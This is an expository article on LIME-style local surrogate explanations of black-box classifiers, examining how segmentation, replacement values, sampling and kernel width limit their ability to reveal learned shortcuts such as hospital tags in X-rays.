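# Local surrogate explanations of black-box classifiers and their limits for detecting learned shortcuts

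## Black-box classifiers, learned shortcuts and local surrogates

A local surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to a complicated one to explain a single prediction. The complicated model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a patient record, to one of several classes. To explain why a classifier marked an email as spam, the analyst makes many altered copies of the email, records how the classifier scores each copy, and uses those scores to fit a model small enough to read. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Kernel SHAP are the best-known methods of this kind. Analysts use them partly to check whether a classifier depends on a pattern that happens to hold in its training data but will not hold where people intend to use it.

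### Inputs, outputs and nothing else

For each class, most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, which users read as a probability, such as 0.93 for "arthritis" and 0.07 for "no arthritis". The label is the class with the highest number. Explanation methods tend to use the number for one class at a time, because slight changes to the input shift it but usually don't change the label.

A classifier is a black box when one examines it only through its inputs and outputs. Sometimes this is the only option, because a company sells access to a model but doesn't release the model itself. Often the internals are available but don't help much. The network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* had 6,963,081 parameters, too many for anyone to read a diagnostic rule from them. Ribeiro,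 Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, see an advantage in using only inputs and outputs, because a method that needs only queries works on any model. An engineer can compare a random forest with a neural network using the same form of explanation, or replace one with the other without teaching users a new form. They concede that in some legal or ethical settings an approximate explanation of a black box may not be acceptable.

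### How shortcuts get into a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Nothing in that process specifies which features the model should use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two classes: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature, though a person would find that obvious.

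Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the rule a model learns, while Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use it for the signal in the data. In the second usage, which is more convenient, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not expected to predict it where the model will be used. That expectation has to come from someone who knows the field, because no statistic computed from the training data alone can identify a feature as a shortcut.

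Shortcuts are common because features that don't define a class often correlate with it. Cows mostly stand on grass, for example, so grass predicts "cow". Once a simple predictor separates the classes, the usual training objective does little to make a network learn other features, and the usual optimisation methods tend to favour simple functions anyway. Collecting more data of the same sort rarely helps because the new data will contain the same correlation.

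### The X-ray with a hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues open with the case of an engineer who works on models that detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She receives a trained network that a hospital is about to deploy, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

The engineer would ordinarily check the network's accuracy on held-out images, which were set aside before training. If the split was random, the tag accompanies arthritis in those images as it did in the training images. If half the patients have arthritis, and the tag appears on 90% of the arthritic knees and 10% of the healthy ones, a network that responds only to the tag will score about 90% on the held-out set. A network that assesses the joint and is right nine times in ten will get the same score, so held-out accuracy won't help her tell the two apart. In a clinic that doesn't use the tag, the first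 network would classify every knee as healthy and miss every case of arthritis.

Something similar has happened with real data. Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, with images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). Their network reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two sources combined and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

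In another experiment in the same study, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only the difference in rates between the two hospitals. With 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. The held-out score rose while the Indiana score appeared to fall, but the Indiana scores are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

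Later accounts tend to overstate this result. For example, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the study "proved" that the pneumonia model relied on hospital-specific artifacts. The study provides good evidence that the model exploited differences between hospitals, but it did not establish which features the model used. The often-mentioned heat map, which highlights a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, comes from a separate network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital. Even that network could identify the hospital without the token, since on average 35.7 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

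Testing on another hospital's images is a better check than held-out accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on a second data set. But an external test exposes only the shortcuts that the new data lack. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that respond to the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. Because hospitals everywhere use chest drains, such a classifier might, as Zech and colleagues point out, transfer well between hospitals and still fail on emergency patients who have not yet been treated.

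### Reliance

Both accuracy figures measure how well a model performs, but the engineer is worried about which features it uses. A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output. To test whether the knee network relies on the tag, she can paste the tag into an X-ray that lacks it and compare the network's outputs before and after.

A correlation between the tag and high arthritis scores does not show that the classifier uses the tag, because tagged images might score highly simply because the knees in them are arthritic. Distinguishing the two explanations requires changing only the tag in an image and comparing the scores before and after.

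Adebayo and colleagues score a model's dependence on the tag by adding it to images that lack it and that the model does not already place in the associated class. The score is the share of these images whose prediction switches to that class. They treat a model as dependent on the signal if the share exceeds 0.85, and as normal if it stays below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. Excluding images already placed in the class makes sense because a severely arthritic knee, for example, may score 0.99 with or without the tag and so would not help measure the tag's effect.

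If two features carry the same information, changing one may not change the output. The hospital-identifying network could identify the hospital from most regions of the image, so erasing the metal token would probably have made little difference, even if the token contributed on other images.

### The surrogate procedure

Pasting in a tag requires a suspicion about tags. A local surrogate starts without one. For the knee X-ray the procedure runs as follows.

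1. Divide the image into parts, which are the units that the explanation can name and remove. For an image these are usually patches of similar neighbouring pixels, perhaps fifty of them; for a text they are words.
2. Remove some of the parts at random, for instance by painting them grey, and repeat until there are hundreds or thousands of altered X-rays with different patches missing.
3. Query the classifier with every altered X-ray and record the probability of arthritis that it returns.
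4. Fit a simple model that predicts the recorded probability from the list of patches that were present. Altered images close to the original usually count for more in the fit.

The simple model is usually linear, meaning that it adds up one number, called a coefficient, for each patch that is present. If the predicted probability of arthritis drops whenever the patch with the tag is grey, that patch gets a large coefficient, and the engineer sees the corner highlighted instead of the joint she expected.

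*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, reports a success of this sort with text. A classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism had 94% held-out accuracy. LIME's explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The shortcut was easier to spot because a reader needs no special training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

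### From global surrogates to LIME

The idea of querying a network to fit a readable model is at least twenty years older than LIME. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. It generates new inputs, labels them using the network, and considers at least 1,000 labelled inputs before choosing each split. The resulting tree is a global surrogate, since it stands in for the network on all inputs. On four data sets, trees with no more than 15 internal nodes matched their networks' predictions on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples. However, the inputs had between 13 and 64 features, while a photograph has many thousands of pixels, so a tree small enough to read is very unlikely to imitate an image classifier on all inputs.

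In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained individual predictions rather than the classifier as a whole. Their local explanation vector is the gradient of the class probability at a given input. For each feature, it gives the direction and rate at which the probability changes when that feature increases slightly. If a classifier outputs only labels, they first fit a second, smooth classifier to imitate it and take the gradient of that. They tested the method on iris flower measurements, using a classifier that separates the species *versicolor* from two others, one with smaller petals and one with larger petals. A single ranking of features for the whole data set could only have put petal size near the top, whereas the individual vectors pointed in opposite directions for the two other species.

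LIME combined the two lines of work. It fits a new surrogate around each input and expresses the result in terms of parts of the input that a person can recognise, whatever features the classifier uses internally. Kernel SHAP followed in 2017 and weighted the altered inputs differently.

Three other kinds of explanation appear repeatedly in the evidence on shortcuts. Gradient maps score each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the output, and computing them normally requires access to the model's internals. Concept methods measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as "striped". Training-example ranking orders the training examples by their influence on a given prediction.

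Reliable figures on how many people use local surrogates are hard to find. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, call LIME one of the most widely adopted techniques in the field and count 21,343 papers that had cited it by 21 January 2025. Citations measure attention from researchers more than use in practice. Padmanabhan and colleagues, writing for clinical researchers in 2026, include LIME among the common methods and describe SHAP as widely used and often considered the "gold standard" for individual predictions, but not all versions of SHAP fit a surrogate.

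### Fidelity, reliance and discovery

Saying that a local surrogate "works" can mean that the surrogate matches the model near a given input, that the model relies on the feature the surrogate highlights, or that an auditor who did not know about the shortcut would discover it by using the surrogate.

The question about matching concerns local fidelity and is the easiest of the three to answer, because the engineer can compare the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's on the altered inputs. A close match does not fully show what the classifier relies on. If the patch containing the hospital tag also contains the edge of the kneecap, the surrogate may reproduce the classifier's outputs almost perfectly and give that patch a large coefficient. The engineer would still have to change the tag alone to tell whether the tag or the bone was responsible.

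An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. A heat map that highlights the knee joint is plausible to a radiologist whether or not the network used the joint. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that faithfulness should not be judged by people's opinions of an explanation or by how much it improves their work. To show why improved work is poor evidence, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions even though every explanation would be false. They also think perfect faithfulness is impossible, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and they prefer to ask how faithful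 a method is for particular models and inputs.

Discovering a shortcut depends on the user as well as the method. If the engineer happens to explain the prediction for an X-ray without a tag, no patch contains the tag, so no coefficient can reveal its effect. If she explains a tagged one, she still has to notice the highlighted corner, take it seriously, and guess that the pattern extends to other images. Researchers disagree about whether explanations help users who do not already know the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues found the methods they tested ineffective for such users, while *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even then. Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient maps, a concept method and training-example ranking, so their negative result is only indirect evidence about LIME and Kernel SHAP.

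## Dividing an input into parts and removing them

A local surrogate can only score the parts that someone has divided the input into. Its coefficients also depend on what replaces a removed part, because most image classifiers can't accept an image with a missing region. The choice of parts or of replacement can determine whether the engineer sees the hospital tag in her knee X-rays, though analysts often treat both choices as technical details.

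### Words, regions and bins

A mask is a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each part, where 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it. The surrogate takes masks as input, but the classifier cannot, so for each mask the program must build a text, image or table row that the classifier accepts.

For text, LIME's parts are the distinct words, as *bLIMEy* (2019) describes. The sentence "the film was not good but not long" has eight words but seven parts, and a 0 for "not" removes both occurrences. LIME either deletes the word or replaces it with a placeholder such as "UNK" (for "unknown").

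For images, a segmentation algorithm marks out patches called superpixels. Two common algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, group pixels by colour and position. The program fills each superpixel that has a 0 in the mask with a replacement value, often grey or the average colour.

For tabular data, LIME's public code first cuts each numerical variable into bins at the quantiles of the training data, according to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), so the analyst needs some of that data as well as access to the classifier. Suppose the quartiles of age in a patient database are 38, 50 and 63. For a patient aged 52, the part is "age between 50 and 63". An altered patient gets a 1 for age if the new age falls in that bin and a 0 otherwise. Since the classifier takes an actual age as input, the program draws one at random from the chosen bin, which *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies as another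 source of randomness. An altered patient with a 1 for age may therefore be 61 instead of 52.

The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, as *LIMEtree* (2020) points out. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) mentions two other programs, one that chooses bins to suit the individual case and one that doesn't use bins. Programs can therefore describe the same prediction in different terms.

### Features that no part contains

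Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose a classifier scores a sepia street scene 0.95 for "retro" and would score the same scene in ordinary colours 0.05. LIME greys out some regions, but the others stay sepia. If a little sepia is enough for a high score, the score stays near 0.95 in almost every altered copy and all the coefficients are near zero. If the score rises with the share of sepia pixels, the largest regions get the largest coefficients, and the explanation highlights the sky and the road. Neither result would suggest to a reader that colour was responsible.

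Any other overall shift in hue has the same effect, and so does blur. Covering any region of a blurred photograph with a grey patch also adds sharp edges that the original lacked. A classifier that relies on blur might respond to those edges wherever the patch falls.

The same difficulty affects word order in text. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" contain the same words, and masking can remove words but not reorder them. If a classifier reacts to "not" only when it comes before "good", LIME could give both words large coefficients, but it wouldn't show that their order mattered.

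Masks for images and text also only remove things and never add them. If a classifier calls a lung healthy because the X-ray shows no chest drain, greying out regions of the image would not reveal this. With tabular data, the program can test for this by changing the "chest drain" value from "no" to "yes".

An analyst could avoid some of these limits by defining other parts. For the street scene, one mask entry could stand for the tone of the whole picture, and setting it to 0 would convert the picture to ordinary colours. But she would first have to suspect that the tone mattered, and a local surrogate was supposed to make such suspicions unnecessary.

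### A small tag in a larger region

A hospital tag occupies a definite place in the image, but the segmentation may not give it a region of its own. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues studied this problem in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), using RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes such as letters, forms and invoices. Many of the pages carry an identification code that gives away the class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers lose accuracy when researchers cover the codes. Telnoff and colleagues trained an image network on the collection and explained its predictions with LIME, dividing the pages in several ways. In one, text-recognition software drew a box around each piece of text, and each box served as a part.

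The researchers checked 60 pages by hand. When the parts were text boxes, the code had the largest coefficient on 15 of the pages. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so an analyst who looked at the first few regions would have missed it.

The sample is small, and the comparison favours text boxes because it includes only pages where they ranked the code first. It therefore cannot show how often SLIC found a code that text boxes missed. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the low ranks to SLIC's tendency to merge a small code with the background around it. Merging alone doesn't fully explain a rank of 39, because masking a region that contains the whole code also removes the code, and the region's coefficient should reflect that. A code split between two regions could rank low if the network can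 still recognise either half. The SLIC surrogates also matched the network poorly, with an average R² of 0.218 against 0.557 for text boxes (1 is a perfect match), so some of the low ranks may be noise.

Even when a merged region's coefficient is right, it doesn't show which part of the region mattered, as with the tag and the kneecap. Binning causes the same problem in tables. Suppose a hospital's database records a blood test that nobody ordered as 0, and a model learns that doctors rarely order the test for healthy patients. The zeros fall in the lowest bin along with real low results, so the explanation would name "blood test below 4", and a doctor would probably conclude that the model responds to low readings.

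Finer divisions can isolate a small tag, but they make the explanation less stable. Telnoff and colleagues explained the same pages repeatedly with fresh random masks and compared the rankings of the parts. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.843 when they combined the text boxes with a 4-by-4 grid for the rest of the page, and 0.615 with a 30-by-10 grid. More parts mean more coefficients to estimate, and each estimate is less certain unless the analyst also runs more queries.

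No segmentation algorithm is clearly the right default. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four algorithms and found that the regions LIME marked as relevant varied strongly between them. Quickshift agreed least with the areas a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. This agreement measures how plausible the explanations are to a person, not how faithful they are to the classifier.

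*LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that automatic superpixels can put different objects in one region and are sensitive to noise in the image, and it recommends involving an expert in drawing the regions. This should help when the expert knows which objects matter, but it could make a shortcut nobody suspects harder to detect. For example, a radiologist would probably outline the bones and the joint space carefully and leave the hospital tag in one large background region.

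### When the replacement is evidence

Photographs with half their regions painted grey or black are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examined how classifiers respond to such images by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly classified a complete picture of a flatworm. When random squares were blacked out, it classified the picture as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of squares resembles.

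The problem extended beyond the flatworm image. With half of each image missing, the network's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions had little to do with the original subject. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. In a surrogate, a region's coefficient therefore combines the effect of removing the region's content with the effect of adding a black shape.

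They ran LIME with eight replacement colours to see how much this affects it, and compared the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones did. They also removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. The network's own explanations did no better than random ones or those made for another network. This result is hard to interpret because the test also blacks out regions and so has the same bias. The disagreement between colours is harder to dismiss, since the choice of colour has nothing to do with the network or the photograph.

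Classifiers of medical images can show a similar bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that detected a tumour in a complete brain scan but labelled the scan healthy after they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after random removal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the proportions don't change. If a two-class model labels 50% of the complete scans healthy and 90% of the altered ones, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Because the measure uses only totals, it would also be 0 if removal wrongly switched as many scans from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy.

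Replacing pixels with a fixed value may also fail to remove the information they conveyed, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) covered the whole bird in each of 1,000 photographs, using either grey or a blur. A classifier that had identified 92.3% of the birds correctly still identified 13.3% when they were grey and 26.4% when they were blurred. A greyed-out bird keeps its outline, and the branch or water around it is still visible.

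In another of their examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey covered the background and left the car visible. These results suggest that the background mattered more than the car, but a single altered image can be misleading. The network may have failed because it had never seen a freight car surrounded by grey. As Sridhar and colleagues note, altered inputs are often recognisable as altered, so a dishonest developer can build a model that relies on race or gender but looks harmless when an auditor tests it this way.

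### Masking, deleting and substituting words

Text seems to avoid the problem, because a program can delete a word without choosing a colour to put in its place. But LIME deletes about half the words on average, which often leaves text that no one would write. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words:

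- deleting them
- replacing them with a special mask token
- replacing their internal numerical codes with zeros
- telling the network to ignore their positions
- averaging the network's output over substitutes that a language model proposes

They trained language networks on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with ten training runs for each combination of network and task. They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words by each method and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they used the mask token or had the network ignore the removed positions. On the film reviews, using zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than using the mask token, and averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

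Hase and colleagues take a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text is closer to the network's training data. This inference is reasonable for the first four methods but doubtful for the last. If a language model replaces "terrible" with "great", the new sentence still reads naturally, but the network may change its answer because the meaning has changed.

Hase and colleagues accept that if greying a region lowers a given model's score, the greying caused the drop, even if the resulting image is unusual. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the model learned nothing about inputs it never saw. They imagine a network trained to judge the sentiment of single words. An analyst measures the importance of "fine" by comparing its score with that of the mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose "fine" scores 0.6.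 If the mask token happens to score 0.5, the word counts as positive. If the network is trained again from different random starting values, it may learn the same thing about "fine" but happen to give the mask token 0.7, and the word then counts as negative.

The ranking of words also depends on how they are removed. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) scored each word by removing it alone, without fitting a surrogate. It either deleted the word or averaged over substitutes from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. It then tested each ranking by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell, with lower scores indicating a better ranking. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, deletion scored 0.251 and BERT substitution 0.391 when the test deleted words, but 0.333 and 0.282 when it replaced them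 with BERT's guesses. Each method scored better when the test removed words the same way, so neither result establishes which ranking is closer to what the classifier relies on.

### Changing the classifier

One fix is to include altered inputs in training so that the model is familiar with them. When Hase and colleagues did this, accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares missing, and LIME's explanations for the retrained network then did clearly better than random ones. This works well for a developer who intends to deploy the retrained model. It would help the engineer with the knee X-rays less, because the hospital is about to deploy the original network, and the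 retrained one may rely on the tag to a different degree.

Some networks don't need a replacement value. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a program can leave patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way mostly kept its original predictions or moved to related classes. Its explanations can't vary with the replacement colour, because there isn't one. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. Built-in support for missing values can also increase missingness bias, as Sridhar and colleagues found on two medical tables with XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees.

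Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's outputs without changing the model. They collect its raw class scores for many altered inputs and fit a linear adjustment so that the adjusted scores match the classes the model predicted for the complete inputs. For *m* classes, the adjustment has only *m*² + *m* parameters. On medical images, texts and tables, it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. But the target for an altered scan is always the class predicted for the complete scan, even when the mask has removed the tumour. The adjustment could therefore raise the tumour score of scans in which no tumour remains. The surrogate also describes the adjusted classifier, which is not quite the one in use.

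### Generated replacements

The other approach is to fill the gap with something realistic. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced LIME's grey fill with the output of an inpainter, a network trained to complete pictures with missing areas. When the inpainter replaced the birds in pictures, the classifier still identified 8.9% of them, compared with 13.3% when they were replaced with grey. Random noise did even better on this measure, at 4.4%, but the resulting pictures look unrealistic. They report that explanations made with the inpainter were at least as accurate as the originals on three common tests, and less sensitive to settings. One of those tests checks whether the explanation highlights the labelled object, so an explanation that correctly shows a classifier relying on the background will do badly on it.

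The inpainter was good at replacing a bird with plausible background, but when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and replaced the background instead, it sometimes painted feathers and beaks into the scenery. LIME's random masks remove background as well as objects, so some of its altered images may contain such errors. The surrogate cannot separate the classifier's response to these errors from its response to the missing region.

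A generator that predicts the hidden word very well creates a different problem, because it can make an important word appear irrelevant. One review in the study by Pham and colleagues calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. When "stepping" is hidden, BERT assigns it a probability of 0.979. Suppose a classifier scores the review 0.9 with that word and 0.1 with any other. Deleting the word might well lower the score to 0.1, but averaging over BERT's suggestions gives 0.979 × 0.9 + 0.021 × 0.1, or about 0.88, so the word appears almost irrelevant. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer, the attribution of such words stayed near zero, so it reflected BERT's confidence and had little to do with the classifier.

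LIME removes many words at once, which leaves BERT less context for predicting replacements. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's substitutes did improve LIME on several tests that remove the top-ranked words and retrain the classifier, but did not improve its agreement with words that people had highlighted. Predictable shortcuts could still be a problem. "Posting" and "Host", two of the words that revealed the newsgroup classifier's shortcut, come from a fixed phrase in message headers. A language model that had learned the phrase could restore "Posting" whenever "Host" was left unmasked, and LIME's coefficient for "Posting" would shrink.

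The same thing can happen with images, and it can also give credit to features the classifier ignores. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays have both a tag and a white border, and the other half have neither. The network outputs 0.9 if the tag is present and 0.1 if not, and ignores the border. Assume that grey paint has no effect of its own. Because the tag and the border always appear together in these X-rays, a generator trained on them restores whichever is missing if the other is present. If both are missing, it adds both in half of cases.

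| Parts kept | Output with grey paint | Average output with generated replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and border | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tag only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Border only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the replacement is grey, a linear surrogate that weights the four rows equally gives the tag a coefficient of 0.8 and the border a coefficient of 0. With generated replacements, both coefficients are 0.2. The altered images look more natural, but the explanation no longer distinguishes the feature the network uses from one that only occurs alongside it. Shortcuts arise from correlations in the training data, so a generator trained on the same data is likely to have learned those correlations too.

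Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat removing a part as a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent. The program can replace the feature with a fixed value, with values drawn from the data regardless of the parts it keeps, or with values drawn to fit those parts. The last two are guaranteed to give the same result only when the features are independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. For in-filled X-rays, that would include the inpainter and its training images, because an inpainter trained on images without hospital tags would be unlikely to paint one back in.

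## Sampling altered inputs and weighting them by distance

An X-ray divided into 50 regions has 2⁵⁰ possible masks, more than a million billion, so LIME can query the classifier on only a tiny sample of them. It draws masks at random and gives each altered copy a sample weight, so copies closer to the original count for more. These two steps determine what "local" means in a local surrogate, and they are why two runs on the same X-ray can highlight different regions.

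### Drawing the masks

In the 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues make each altered copy of an input by choosing how many parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choosing at random which ones. For an image divided into 50 regions, about 12% of the copies keep at least 45.

The released code follows this scheme closely for text but not for images. For images, it keeps each region independently with probability one half, so the number kept clusters around 25. About 97% of copies keep between 18 and 32, and the chance that a copy keeps 45 or more is about 2 in a billion.

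For tables, LIME's code draws a bin for each variable according to how common the bin is in the training data. With quartiles, it draws the patient's own bin about one time in four, so a typical altered patient shares only about a quarter of the real patient's bins. If the analyst turns binning off, the code draws numerical values from a normal distribution, which by default centres on the average of the training data, according to LIME's documentation. Patients aged 20 and 90 therefore get altered patients from the same distribution, unless the analyst sets an option that centres it on the patient. The project's roadmap, in a copy of the code on uithub, lists better sampling for tables as something still to work out.

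The documentation gives these other defaults:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

### Sample weights

Ribeiro and colleagues give each altered copy the sample weight

exp(−*D*²/*σ*²)

where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* is the kernel width. The unaltered input has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. A copy at distance *σ* has a weight of 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. At least one released version takes the square root of the whole expression, which has the same effect as making *σ* about 1.4 times larger.

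For images, the code measures distance between masks. The original's mask is all ones. If a copy keeps *k* of *d* regions, the cosine of the angle between the two masks is *k*/√(*kd*), which simplifies to √(*k*/*d*). Cosine distance is 1 minus this, so *D* = 1 − √(share of regions kept). With the default width of 0.25:

- a copy that keeps 90% of the regions has *D* = 0.05 and a weight of about 0.96
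- a copy that keeps 50% has *D* = 0.29 and a weight of about 0.25
- a copy that keeps 10% has *D* = 0.68 and a weight of about 0.0006

This distance doesn't depend on how large the removed regions are. Greying out a background region that fills a third of the X-ray adds as much distance as greying out the hospital tag. An implementation could instead measure the distance between the images themselves, and another version of LIME, documented by DEEL, allows either kind of distance.

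The default width for text is 100 times the default for images, but the text code also multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so the two are equivalent. This difference in scale is easy to miss when moving a setting from one program to another. DIANNA's *lime_image*, which wraps LIME's image code, has a default width of 25. Because the distance runs from 0 to 1, that width gives every copy a weight of at least 0.998, so distance has practically no effect.

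The default for tables is also wide. With binning on, the squared Euclidean distance is the number of variables whose bin differs from the real patient's. If *m* of *d* variables differ, the weight is exp(−*m*/(0.5625*d*)). An altered patient who differs in every variable still has a weight of 0.17, regardless of how many variables the table has.

Distance is also harder to define when a table mixes categories with unbinned numbers, because someone has to decide how many years' difference in age should count as much as a difference in blood group. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, from a teaching text by a statistics group in Munich, describes a distance measure with a setting for this trade-off, but notes that choosing a distance for mixed data may remain difficult.

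### A local sample without near neighbours

Among 1,000 altered copies of an image divided into 50 regions, the copy closest to the original typically keeps only about 36 regions. Sample weights can't make up for this, because they only change how much each copy counts. At the default width, a copy with 32 regions counts about seven times as much as a copy with 18, but weighting raises the average number of regions kept only from 25 to 26.5. The surrogate therefore mostly describes how the classifier responds to images that are half grey.

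This could hide a shortcut. Suppose the knee network responds to the hospital tag only when it recognises a knee, which requires at least 40 of the 50 regions. On the complete X-ray, it outputs 0.9 with the tag and 0.1 without it. On copies with fewer than 40 regions, it outputs 0.5. The chance that even one of 1,000 copies keeps at least 40 regions is about 1%, so LIME would almost always record 0.5 for every altered copy. The tag's coefficient would be about the same as any other region's, although erasing the tag alone would reverse the diagnosis. With the sampling scheme from the 2016 paper, more than 200 of the 1,000 copies would keep at least 40 regions, and the tag's coefficient would be clearly larger than the others.

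Real networks don't have such a sharp threshold. But Jain and colleagues found that greying out half of a photograph changes the predictions of ordinary image networks, so a network may well respond differently to a tag in those photographs than in complete ones.

### Wide and narrow kernels

A wide kernel makes the surrogate average over the classifier's behaviour far from the input being explained. Suppose a classifier's risk score is *x*², where *x* is a patient's weight in standard deviations from the average, so that both underweight and overweight patients score high. (This score isn't a probability, but it simplifies the arithmetic.) For a patient at *x* = 1, the score rises with weight at a rate of 2. If the program draws values from a normal distribution centred on the average patient, the surrogate's slope is 4/(2 + *σ*²), where *σ* is the kernel width. A width of 0.1 gives a slope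 of 1.99, and a width of 0.75, LIME's default for one column, gives 1.56. A width of 5 gives 0.15, and an analyst would conclude that weight hardly matters to this patient's score.

A narrow kernel avoids that problem but wastes most of the queries. For images, the weights at three widths are:

| Regions kept | *σ* = 0.1 | *σ* = 0.25 | *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
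| 10% | practically 0 | 0.0006 | 0.63 |

The documentation of ELI5, a package that explains text classifiers in a similar way, warns that a width of 1.0 makes the distance between texts irrelevant, and the right-hand column shows roughly why. With a width of 0.1, almost all the copies lose their influence. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 copies with 50 regions, it is about 840 at a width of 0.25 and about 74 at a width of 0.1, which is very few for estimating 50 coefficients. At that width, the 1,000 copies also have a combined weight of only about 2, while the unaltered X-ray has a weight of 1 and provides no information about which region matters.

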